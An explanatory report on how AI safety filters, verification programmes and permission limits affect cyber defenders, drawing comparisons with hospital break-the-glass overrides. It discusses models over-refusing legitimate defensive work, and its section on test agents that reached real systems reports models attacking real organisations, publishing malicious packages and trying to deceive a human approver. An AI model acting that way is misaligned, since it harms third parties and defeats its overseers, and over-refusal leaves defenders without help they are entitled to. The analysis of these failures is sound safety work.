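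On 20 October 2026, Axios reported that AI models helping OpenCode respond to an attack had stopped cooperating partway through. OpenCode makes a tool that uses AI models to write software. *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a summary of the report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, says the attackers obtained some customers' API keys, the codes that let a program use a company's AI models. Poireault (2026) adds in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* that the breach affected a service called the OpenCode Console.

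Dax Raad, OpenCode's co-creator, said that the attack lasted 48 hours straight and that the company had to keep its own AI agents running throughout. Advanced models helped with the investigation at first but began to refuse when it reached code that might be malicious, even though OpenCode was defending its own systems. A defender can therefore start an investigation with a model's help and lose that help at the most technical stage.

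OpenCode then gained access to Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme that gives verified defenders a less restricted model. OpenCode had applied before the attack, and OpenAI happened to accept it during the attack, according to two Yale law students writing in Mint. A company that had not already applied might have waited much longer.

OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cancelled the exposed keys and dealt with charges for unauthorised use. None of the accounts attributes the loss of any key to a refusal or records how long OpenCode was without a model that would help. Raad acknowledged the company needed to be more proactive and said it had made many improvements within days.

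### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often models refuse defenders, which two well-publicised attacks are too few to show. The researchers, all at the AI company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 requests that students made to three models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the requests had a legitimate purpose, so any refusal was a mistake.

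The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 6.6%. These figures include outright refusals, answers that deflected the question, such as advice to consult a professional, and vague answers that left out the useful details. The researchers identified all three with software that searched for typical phrases, so some answers may have been misclassified.

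| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a computer harder to break into) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis (studying a malicious program) | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment (looking for weak points) | 22.7% |
| Incident response (dealing with an attack) | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The students' log analysis requests drew no refusals, which seems to conflict with what happened at Hugging Face. But Hugging Face sent the models large amounts of real attack code, while the students' questions about logs shared little wording with an attack. The models were also different. The same task can involve very different material, so the type of task doesn't reliably predict whether a filter will intervene.

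The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload", and 11.2% of those that did not. The researchers tested how well different information predicted refusals, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Attack-related words and claims of authorisation together scored 0.57, while a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have learned to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in meaning, and banning a list of words would not reproduce their behaviour.

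The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. Students may have mentioned it mainly when asking for something that sounded dangerous, which could explain part of the gap. When the researchers removed these statements from refused requests and tried again, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, because a model may answer on a second attempt what it refused on the first.

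The researchers suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them. The attacks that Anthropic discovered in 2025 give that association some basis, but it penalises honest users for giving information that a human colleague would ask for.

All three models date from 2024, and the rates may be quite different now. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the head of a software team describes how two 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused the team's security requests. Security specialists told InternetUA that even after a company had verified them, the same request could get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next, and then a refusal. These accounts show that false refusals still happen, but not whether the rate has changed since 2024, because they don't count the requests that the models answered.

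### Filters on biology

Legitimate research in biology can also resemble misuse. A scientist who develops vaccines may need to know how a virus escapes the immune system, which would also interest someone who wanted to make the virus more dangerous.

In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its classifiers for guarding against chemical, biological and similar weapons had cut the success rate of attempts to trick a model from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. They also raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, Anthropic reported that a newer version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

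A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate among biologists. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is about advanced biology, and all refusals occur in these conversations. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean the classifier refuses half of the biology conversations. To find out how often researchers are refused, a developer would have to measure their refusal rate separately.

A strict filter is easier to justify in biology than in network security, because an engineered disease could kill far more people than a typical computer break-in, and most biologists can wait a day or ask a colleague. During a fast-moving outbreak, though, a delay of days could matter to them too.

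### What the filters prevent

How much misuse filters have stopped is hard to measure. A company can count its refusals, but it seldom learns what the person asking would have done with an answer, or whether they found one elsewhere.

Some attackers get past the filters. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports only ten policy blocks in more than 1,000 sessions in which attackers used AI models. The researchers themselves ran into several blocks while building a tool to analyse the logs. But records left by successful attackers are a biased sample, because an attacker blocked at the first request would have had little reason to continue for hundreds of sessions. The attackers also used older models than those defenders complained about in the summer of 2026.

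Another advantage of a hosted model is that its developer can watch for suspicious use. Anthropic discovered the 2025 attacks this way, but only after the hackers had succeeded against some of their targets. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor people who run it on their own computers.

Filters may also force attackers to use weaker models. The size of this benefit depends on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. Frank Teruel, an executive at the security company Arkose Labs, put the gap at a few months in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* and pointed out that nobody can add a classifier to copies already downloaded. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from a Washington research institute, notes that by most assessments, China will match the hacking ability of the leading American models in slightly less than a year, if it has not already.

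Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that the open-weight GLM-5.3 reached the ability of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public because of its skill at hacking. He first made the comparison a few weeks before the end of October, when GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month, which implies that it was released roughly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

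Five months is valuable if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the best models find. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that they have not used it well so far, because AI has sped up finding flaws but not fixing them. If the same flaws remain when an open-weight model catches up, the filter has only delayed some attacks.

People also disagree about how much harm follows when attackers do catch up. Anthropic warned in April that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread. Lambert first argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos itself had been open-weight, since he saw little public evidence that GLM-5.3 had changed much. By 30 October, after a run of serious flaws came to light in widely used software, he largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous. He notes that finding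 a flaw is only one step in an attack. But victims may take weeks or months to discover and report a break-in, so the lack of public evidence soon after a release is only mildly reassuring.

The gap in capability between open-weight and hosted models limits both the harm of false refusals and the benefit of filters. If an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 is good enough for a refused defender, it may also be good enough for a refused attacker, and the filter then does little harm and little good. If the gap is large, both lose a lot by switching. So if open-weight models make filters pointless, they also make false refusals less serious.

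An attacker can choose a model, set it up and practise with it before starting, but a defender who has never run one may have to find the hardware and learn to use the model during the attack.

### Harm or delay?

In June 2026, after the Trump administration acted against Anthropic's newest models, dozens of security leaders warned that this might weaken American defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The warning is plausible, but it was a forecast about a government's action against whole models, which is a much broader restriction than a filter that refuses some requests.

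To show that a refusal caused harm, an investigator would have to find out what the attacker did between the refusal and when the defenders got help elsewhere. The delay matters only if the attacker used it to steal or destroy something. No public account of the Hugging Face case or the OpenCode case gives that level of detail.

Slow detection probably gave the intruder at Hugging Face more time than the refusals did. The intruder spread through the network over a weekend, and the company afterwards improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

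The student competition could have provided better evidence, because every team faced attackers and received a score. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its score, but their main results don't include this comparison. Even a clear correlation would have been hard to interpret, because weaker teams might ask different questions.

Many defenders can also manage without the most advanced models, experts told Axios in *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). It adds that high prices and changing access rules already put those models out of reach of most small and medium-sized companies. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) describes a security firm, Aisle, that combines hosted models with open ones trained on its own expertise. A false refusal is unlikely to be the main weakness of a company with no security staff.

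Companies also switch to open-weight models for reasons other than filters. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the security company Crowdfense, told InternetUA that his colleagues use local systems to look for flaws so that the material does not leave their control. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars. Other companies switch to save money. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. A count of defenders who use such models would therefore overstate the effect of refusals.

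The danger may grow as companies hand more of their defence to AI agents. A person whose request is refused can rephrase it, try another model or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might instead fail silently, leaving a system exposed while reporting that the job is complete. Their study covered only single requests, so it did not test this. A company could test its own agent before an attack by giving it old samples of malicious code and checking that it alerts a person whenever a model refuses.

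## Exceptions for emergencies and verified users

A restriction does less harm if people with a good reason can get past it. An organisation can approve some of them in advance, as a company does when it gives certain employees a key. It can also let people lift the restriction immediately in a crisis and review their reasons afterwards. Examples of this kind of emergency override include a ship's captain switching off AIS and recording why, and the emergency code for a cockpit door.

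Approval in advance takes time, and it excludes people who never applied or cannot prove who they are. It can still fail if an approved person is dishonest or loses a password. An emergency override takes seconds and excludes few people, but it works just as well for someone with a bad reason, and the organisation may not find out unless somebody reviews the records.

### Breaking the glass

Hospitals have long used emergency overrides. Suppose an unconscious patient arrives, and the doctor on duty works in a department that has never treated him. The record system would normally block her from opening his file. With an override, she can give a reason and check his allergies within seconds.

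Hospitals call emergency access to restricted records break-the-glass access. *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* (Stark, Gewald and colleagues, 2018) traces the name to the glass that people break to reach a fire alarm. Restricting access is meant to stop staff from reading the records of neighbours, colleagues or celebrities out of curiosity, but it can mean that a doctor treats a patient without knowing something important. Røstad's Norwegian doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), gives priority to avoiding the second risk in a crisis.

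Hospitals usually make the override somewhat harder to use. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access to Norwegian patient records, lists the most common measures. Users have to give a reason and retype their password, and they may see only part of the record for a limited time. The Norwegian guidance in *Fact sheet 14 Access control* also requires the hospital to follow up each emergency access as a departure from the rules.

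### When overrides become routine

Following up every override is practical only if overrides are rare. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system and found that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. It concluded that checking the log for misuse was not feasible, because the log was huge and many of the reasons in it were stock phrases or uninformative.

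Hystad gives figures from Røstad's later thesis for eight hospitals in central Norway over one month. Staff used the system's emergency override 67 times. They used its other override, for legitimate work that the access rules did not provide for, 54,096 times, or in 17% of all record openings.

If a reviewer needed two minutes for each case, reviewing a month's emergency overrides would take a little over two hours. Reviewing the month's 54,000 general overrides would take about 1,800 hours, or full-time work for about 11 people. Keeping the two separate makes the emergency override easy to monitor, but a snooper would presumably use the general one, where misuse would be harder to spot among so many other uses.

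Most of these overrides probably had an innocent cause, because access rules tend to follow a hospital's departments, while patients move between departments as their diagnosis changes. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, overrides accounted for about 15% of opened documents. About a third of the staff who used them most did not consciously choose a reason from the list. When researchers interviewed 17 frequent users, about half found the override irritating and about half said people get used to it.

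Some nurses also override the lock on automated medicine cabinets for medicines that are not urgent, and so skip the pharmacist's check, according to *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets. Queues and unclear rules encourage these overrides, and doctors can reduce them by writing prescriptions sooner.

An on-screen warning stops some people from opening restricted records. At a hospital in Porto, only a defined group of staff could freely open genetic test reports, as Portuguese law required. In May 2009, the hospital began to warn everyone else who tried to open a report and ask them for a reason. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues report in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* that by the end of 2012, people outside the group had tried to open reports 5,608 times and had given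 up in 45% of cases.

Those who gave up may have included both snoopers and doctors who needed the report. Some may have closed the window and tried again, since the three people who overrode most often also gave up often. One of the three overrode the restriction 131 times and always chose the same reason, "I belong or should belong to the authorised group". That could have been true, in which case the hospital should have updated its list. Ferreira and colleagues did not know whether anyone was checking the reasons.

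The reasons users give for overrides can still help improve the normal rules, as Røstad and Edsberg suggested. In Porto, 525 of the 3,071 overrides came with a note that the user was the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. If the system let doctors open the results of tests they had ordered, they wouldn't need those overrides, and reviewers would have fewer to check.

### Finding misuse in the log

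Some staff misuse their access. In the first seven months of 2018, a monitoring system at a large American medical centre flagged 444 employees for opening the records of patients they were not treating, according to *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*.

Hospitals cannot find such cases by reading whole logs. Fabbri and LeFevre's *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan's hospitals recorded over 4 million log entries in one week. Their software looks for an innocent explanation for each access, such as an appointment, so that reviewers can concentrate on the accesses it can't explain. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that the software could explain over 94% of accesses. If it left 6% of that week's entries unexplained, reviewers would still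 have 240,000 to check.

Other software looks for suspicious behaviour. In a Norwegian trial that Hystad describes, a program scored about 7.3 million record openings at Oslo University Hospital. It scored 150 of them especially high, and the hospital passed 29 to managers. People can easily review 150 cases, but the trial could not show how much misuse the program missed. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018), a study of overrides at an Amsterdam hospital, compares employees with their peers. The comparison can find one unusual nurse, but it would probably miss a habit that a whole department shares.

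Knowing that someone may check the log can also deter staff from reading records they need. In one Norwegian survey, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once left information unread because the system would log their access. In another, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that logging had stopped them from reading something they should have read for their work. Both figures are self-reported and neither measures harm to patients, but they suggest that tighter review carries its own risk.

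A hospital can also limit what an override reveals. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a system that would infer the type of emergency and release only the relevant records. Someone misusing the override would learn less, but if the system inferred the wrong type of emergency, it could withhold records the doctor needed.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

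A hospital knows its employees and can dismiss those who abuse an override, but an AI company deals mostly with strangers, many of them in other countries. A review the next day would do little to deter a criminal who uses a model to break into a network. AI developers have therefore relied mainly on approval in advance.

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced a single tier of verified access with three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out what each permits.

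| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted work** | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks and writing code that exploits flaws | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| **Who can apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| **Number of users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
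| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target review time because Anthropic examines each organisation in depth with the US government. An organisation that applies for either tier can use a lower tier while it waits, if it qualifies.

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. A security firm that wants Red Team Access also needs evidence of its work, such as a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without accreditation can qualify only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers. Otherwise, it is limited to Defense Access.

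Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. The programme does not loosen the filters on biology either. Approved users may get refusals for work their tier allows, because Anthropic is still adjusting its filters.

Users generally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without doing so. For others, the requirement may be a serious obstacle because the records of an attack can contain passwords and customers' data.

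An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains why the company turns applicants down. Anthropic must be able to confirm who an organisation is and what it does. It also considers whether someone could divert the model to another use or force the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

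An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name, although it cannot reveal what someone intends to do. Attackers can get around the check by taking over an approved account. To make this harder, Anthropic requires a second login step and makes users replace their API keys at least every seven days. Someone who stole a new key could still use it for almost a week if nobody noticed, which is longer than the whole attack on OpenCode. Anthropic already prohibits long-lived keys for the higher tiers and will prohibit them for Defense Access from 15 December 2026.

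### A small developer's objections

People who work on their own software may resent having to prove that they are not criminals. In techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an Estonian software engineer describes asking Claude to look for easy security improvements in a product he was developing. Claude found a flaw that needed only a one-line fix, but then a filter stopped the work. He objected to waiting several days for approval, showing his passport and giving up control over his data. He also pointed out that criminals can use open-weight models without asking anyone.

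He used an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, to prove that the flaw existed, fix it and check the result. The filter delayed him and made him quite angry, but apparently didn't lead to a break-in. A developer who didn't know how to use another model might have left the flaw unfixed.

Anthropic says ordinary users can review code and patch known flaws without joining the programme, but warns that its filters may block attempts to prove a flaw is exploitable. In small companies, the same person often writes the product and handles its security, so a rule that separates ordinary programming from security work can interrupt a single task.

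The engineer compares AI models to kitchen knives, which people can buy without asking permission. But a capable model could help one person attack thousands of computers, many more targets than anyone could reach with a knife. The comparison works better for tasks that open-weight models can already do.

### OpenAI's programmes and limited releases

OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a less restricted model could ask for an invitation. OpenAI's later Daybreak programme includes the Daybreak Blue access that OpenCode received during its attack. Like Anthropic, OpenAI gives verified users more freedom in stages, so someone who only needs to study malicious code does not also get help writing it.

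A developer can also restrict a new model before deciding how widely to release it. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 but offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software received access.

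Starting with these organisations had a clear advantage. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who will never use Mythos. But the first release left out most small companies and independent researchers, and a fix to Windows does not help a shop with a flaw in its own website.

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's developers fixed that one, but more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the project, so the number found greatly overstated how much safer users were.

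Every tier of the verification programme now includes newer Mythos models, and individuals with a paid plan can apply for the first tier. Organisations that were already in Glasswing move to the Specialized tier, and Anthropic says they do not need new approval for current models.

In September 2026, OpenAI restricted one use of GPT-6 Astra rather than the whole model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. Unlike Mythos Preview, Astra was available to people who wanted it for other work. But the protection depends on the filter, because anyone who gets past it already has access to the model.

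Finding flaws before attackers do can also create an emergency for defenders. In October, OpenAI announced that its AI had found two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, according to Mint. The flaws let a stranger take over any affected site. The US National Security Agency urged businesses to fix them immediately or take their sites offline, and at least nine countries took down government websites as a precaution. A limited release gives software makers a head start. But once they publish a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, so thousands of site owners need to act at the same time.

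### Approval times and attack times

Attackers can move much faster than any of these approval processes. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that in 2024 criminals took an average of 48 minutes to spread from the first computer they compromised to another on the same network. A full attack usually lasts longer. The intruder at Hugging Face spread over a weekend, and the attack on OpenCode lasted 48 hours.

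If OpenCode had applied for Anthropic's first tier when its attack began, an answer exactly on the two-day target would have come as the attack ended. In October, Anthropic's target was still seven business days, and an answer that took that long would have come more than a week too late. After approval, an administrator in many companies still has to switch on access for the right people, and customers who use Mythos through an outside cloud provider wait about five more business days.

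These delays hardly matter to a company that applies months before an attack, but they hurt companies that first learn of the programme when a model refuses to help them. Such companies are likely to be small and to lack security staff, who would have known to apply. Faster decisions would help them but would also give reviewers less time to notice a false identity.

### A government emergency line

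In an October 2026 article in Mint, two Yale law students proposed an emergency override for AI models, which they compared to the American emergency number 911. A person or organisation under attack would be able to call the government and get monitored access to leading models without the usual filters for a limited time, such as 72 hours.

They argue that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, is well placed to run the line. It has warned organisations of attacks more than 4,300 times since late 2022, sometimes before the victims knew. It also knows nearly 7,800 operators of critical infrastructure because they use its free service for finding weak points.

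The most obvious danger is that an attacker calls and pretends to be a victim. The students reply that lying to a federal agency is a crime, which should deter impostors. This might deter an American fraudster, but it would hardly deter a hacker working for a foreign government. Three days of access may also be long enough for an impostor to find a serious flaw, which they could still exploit after the access ended.

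The acceptable number of impostors depends on how much harm they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to the line saves each genuine victim an average of $50,000, while each impostor uses it to cause an extra $2 million of damage. The line would then do more harm than good if it admitted more than one impostor for every 40 genuine victims. If impostors could have caused most of that damage with an open-weight model anyway, the extra damage would be smaller, and the line could admit more of them before doing more harm than good.

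Stolen credentials make impostors harder to detect. An intruder who controls a company's email could apply in its name, answer CISA's questions and delete CISA's messages before anyone at the company saw them. It would be safer for CISA to call a phone number it had on file before the attack. It has such records for companies that use its services, but it may have none for a small software firm.

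The government would also need enough staff, and the developers would need enough computing power. CISA's 4,300 warnings average about three a day. The FBI announced in October that a single criminal gang, SafePay, had broken into at least 600 businesses and infrastructure operators. If a flaw like those in PHP led 600 victims to call within three days, the line would have to handle 200 calls a day, and reviewers would have less time to check each caller.

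The hospital evidence suggests that if ordinary approval remained slow, companies would be tempted to describe routine security work as an emergency, and reviewers could end up with too many cases to check. Approving routine defensive work quickly by other means would help developers keep the emergency line for emergencies.

The government could also limit what callers can do. A victim usually needs help to read logs, analyse malicious code and block the attacker's way in, and seldom needs to write new attack tools. Access similar to Anthropic's first tier would cover most of this work and be less useful to an impostor than a model with no filters. But the model might still refuse to help a defender who had to reproduce the attack to test a repair.

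The students cite the Telecommunications Service Priority programme as a precedent. Under it, phone companies repair the lines of important organisations first, but an organisation has to register its lines before they fail. An AI emergency line could work similarly, with companies proving their identity in advance and calling only to activate their access. This would let them start within minutes, but an unregistered company would still have to prove its identity during the attack.

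## Human approval and permission limits on AI agents and weapons

The people who run an AI agent can limit what it does by keeping it on a computer with no internet connection, withholding passwords, denying it permission to delete files, or requiring a person's approval before it uses a tool. These limits reduce the harm an agent can do if it makes mistakes or an attacker hijacks it, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads. But companies also use agents to defend their networks, and the same limits can stop those agents from acting in time.

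### What an agent can do and how fast it can do it

Withholding a permission makes an action impossible, while requiring approval only slows it down. For example, a company worried that its agent might delete the backups could deny it permission to delete them or require a person to approve each deletion.

| | The agent has no right to delete backups | A person must approve each deletion |
|---|---|---|
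| **The agent makes a mistake** | The deletion fails | The deletion fails if the person notices the mistake |
| **The company urgently needs a deletion** | The agent cannot help | The agent can help after a wait |
| **Main weakness** | Somebody has to predict what the agent will never need | The person may be asleep, busy or careless |

Requiring human approval for an AI agent's actions slows defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's own agent does not wait for approval. Limiting the permissions of a company's agent restricts both sides, because an intruder who takes over the agent gets only the permissions it already had.

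An AI agent defending a network has limited time to act, as the sentries in Beirut did. Suppose an intruder logs in with a stolen password, and the agent notices after one minute and could disable the account in ten seconds. If it must wait 12 minutes for the on-call engineer's approval, the intruder has just over 13 minutes in the network instead of just over one.

Whether that wait is worthwhile depends on how much the agent's mistakes cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent acting alone would wrongly lock out employees 20 times a year, at $5,000 each time, and that a reviewer would prevent 18 of these lockouts. Approval would then prevent $90,000 of losses a year. If the delay also raises the chance of losing $1 million in an intrusion by 30 percentage points, it adds $300,000 of expected loss per intrusion. Approval is therefore worthwhile only if there are fewer than 0.3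 intrusions a year, or about one every three years. If each mistake instead wiped a database and cost $500,000, approval would prevent $9 million of losses a year and be worthwhile below 30 intrusions a year.

A company can let an AI agent lock accounts on its own, because staff can reverse a lockout in minutes, but require approval for deletions. An attacker might exploit this by making employees' accounts look hijacked, so that the agent locks everyone out. Requiring approval after, say, ten lockouts an hour would limit the damage and still allow a fast response to most intrusions.

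### Test agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total.

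The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a simulated network and retrieving a hidden piece of data. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The earliest incidents happened in April, and the two organisations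 that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the incidents.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had an open connection, so this rate does not show how likely an agent with one is to attack somebody. The models also lacked the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products, though they kept their safety training.

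The sentence saying the models had no internet access was false, and it may have made matters worse by giving them a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. A month later it gave more weight to the models' behaviour. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security, but also the models' "motivated reasoning" and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

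The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident the same month, but it had deliberately left the internet connection open. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. But most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents built on what it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Faulty instructions had also led some agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI notes that this cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed.

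In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

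### The cost of closing the connection

Both organisations have since tightened their limits. Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep hacking tests offline by default and to check the isolation before every test. It has also added a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person if it detects an agent probing the test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. AISI will require staff to justify internet access in each case, and is building monitoring that can block actions during a test.

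AISI had left the connection open so that agents could download tools and the test would resemble a real attack. Limiting access creates its own risk, because a model that performs poorly offline might do much better with the internet, and a developer who saw only the offline result might release it with weak safeguards. AISI hopes to avoid this with controls that allow some connections and block others. Neither organisation has published a comparison of the same model's results with and without open access, so the size of this risk is unknown.

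### From search to theft in five minutes

Attackers have begun to use AI agents that work much faster than people. On 5 November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* described attacks with ARTEX, an open-source tool in which agents plan and carry out security tests. The attackers used it to search GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for secrets that let applications log in to other services. Their agents then used these secrets to act inside the organisations that owned them.

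In one case, an agent took five minutes to go from searching GitHub to taking data from Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service that stores passwords and keys. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that this was a single observed case, not an average. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes a slower case, in which a group aligned with the Chinese state took almost three hours to go from choosing its targets to gaining privileged access.

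Microsoft reported another fast attack on 1 December. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes*, the attackers were searching an internet provider's customer records seven minutes after the first activity Microsoft detected. They may have had access for longer, and Microsoft could not establish that AI ran the whole operation. Security companies tend to publicise their most striking cases.

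Even so, a defence that relies on a person approving each step would have failed in both of the fastest cases. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes a hypothetical security team that acknowledges every alert within its five-minute target, but the data may be gone before an analyst starts work.

Fast attacks are easier to notice, which helps defenders regain some of the lost time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that the tools used in these attacks "trade stealth for speed", because they generate heavy traffic and touch almost everything they find. It warns that future versions may be stealthier.

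An attack can also start slowly before it speeds up. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intruder who spent about 15.5 hours exploring a company's cloud storage, then tried more than 100 times in about seven minutes to delete its storage accounts. An analyst who needed half an hour to approve a response could not have stopped the deletions once they started, but would have had ample time to act during the exploration.

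### Access decisions that need no approval

The same attack shows how a limit on possible actions can protect a company however fast an attacker moves, because no one has to react. The intruder deleted most of the storage accounts it targeted, but locks and deletion protection that the company had set up beforehand blocked some of the attempts.

Eurasia Review argues that the system holding the data should enforce such decisions itself. In its example, a German manufacturer hires a software vendor to organize drawings belonging to a Japanese customer. The vendor's account reads thousands of files overnight, as it should, then requests one drawing that belongs to someone else. A monitor that looks for unusual traffic volumes would probably miss that request. A file service that checks requests against the limits of the vendor's assignment can refuse it without determining whether the cause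 is a mistake, a stolen password or a faulty agent.

Official guidance is moving in this direction. In September 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, published guidance on the software that connects AI models to an organisation's tools and data. The guidance emphasises restricted access and oversight. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has proposed work on applying identity and authorisation standards to software agents. Neither is a binding global standard. Microsoft's guidance recommends least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task requires.

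Least privilege does not slow anyone who stays within their assignment, but assignments change in an emergency. If a company's storage locks also bind its defending agent, the agent cannot delete a malicious file that an intruder has put in the locked area. Someone has to lift the lock, so the company needs an emergency override, with the problems hospitals have had with theirs. Eurasia Review suggests testing for both kinds of failure in advance. A company can give a supplier harmless test records, including some outside the supplier's assignment, and check whether the permitted work finishes without delay and whether the service refuses the rest.

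### People who approve without reading

Human approval protects only if the human pays attention, and people who see many warnings learn to dismiss them. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts in their prescribing systems. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about insecure connections, compared with about 33% for Firefox users. For warnings about malicious websites, the figure was below 25% in both browsers. Whether people heed a warning seems to depend a great deal on its design and how often such warnings are right.

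Attackers can exploit fatigue. In 2022, an intruder got into Uber's network after a contractor received repeated login requests and finally accepted one.

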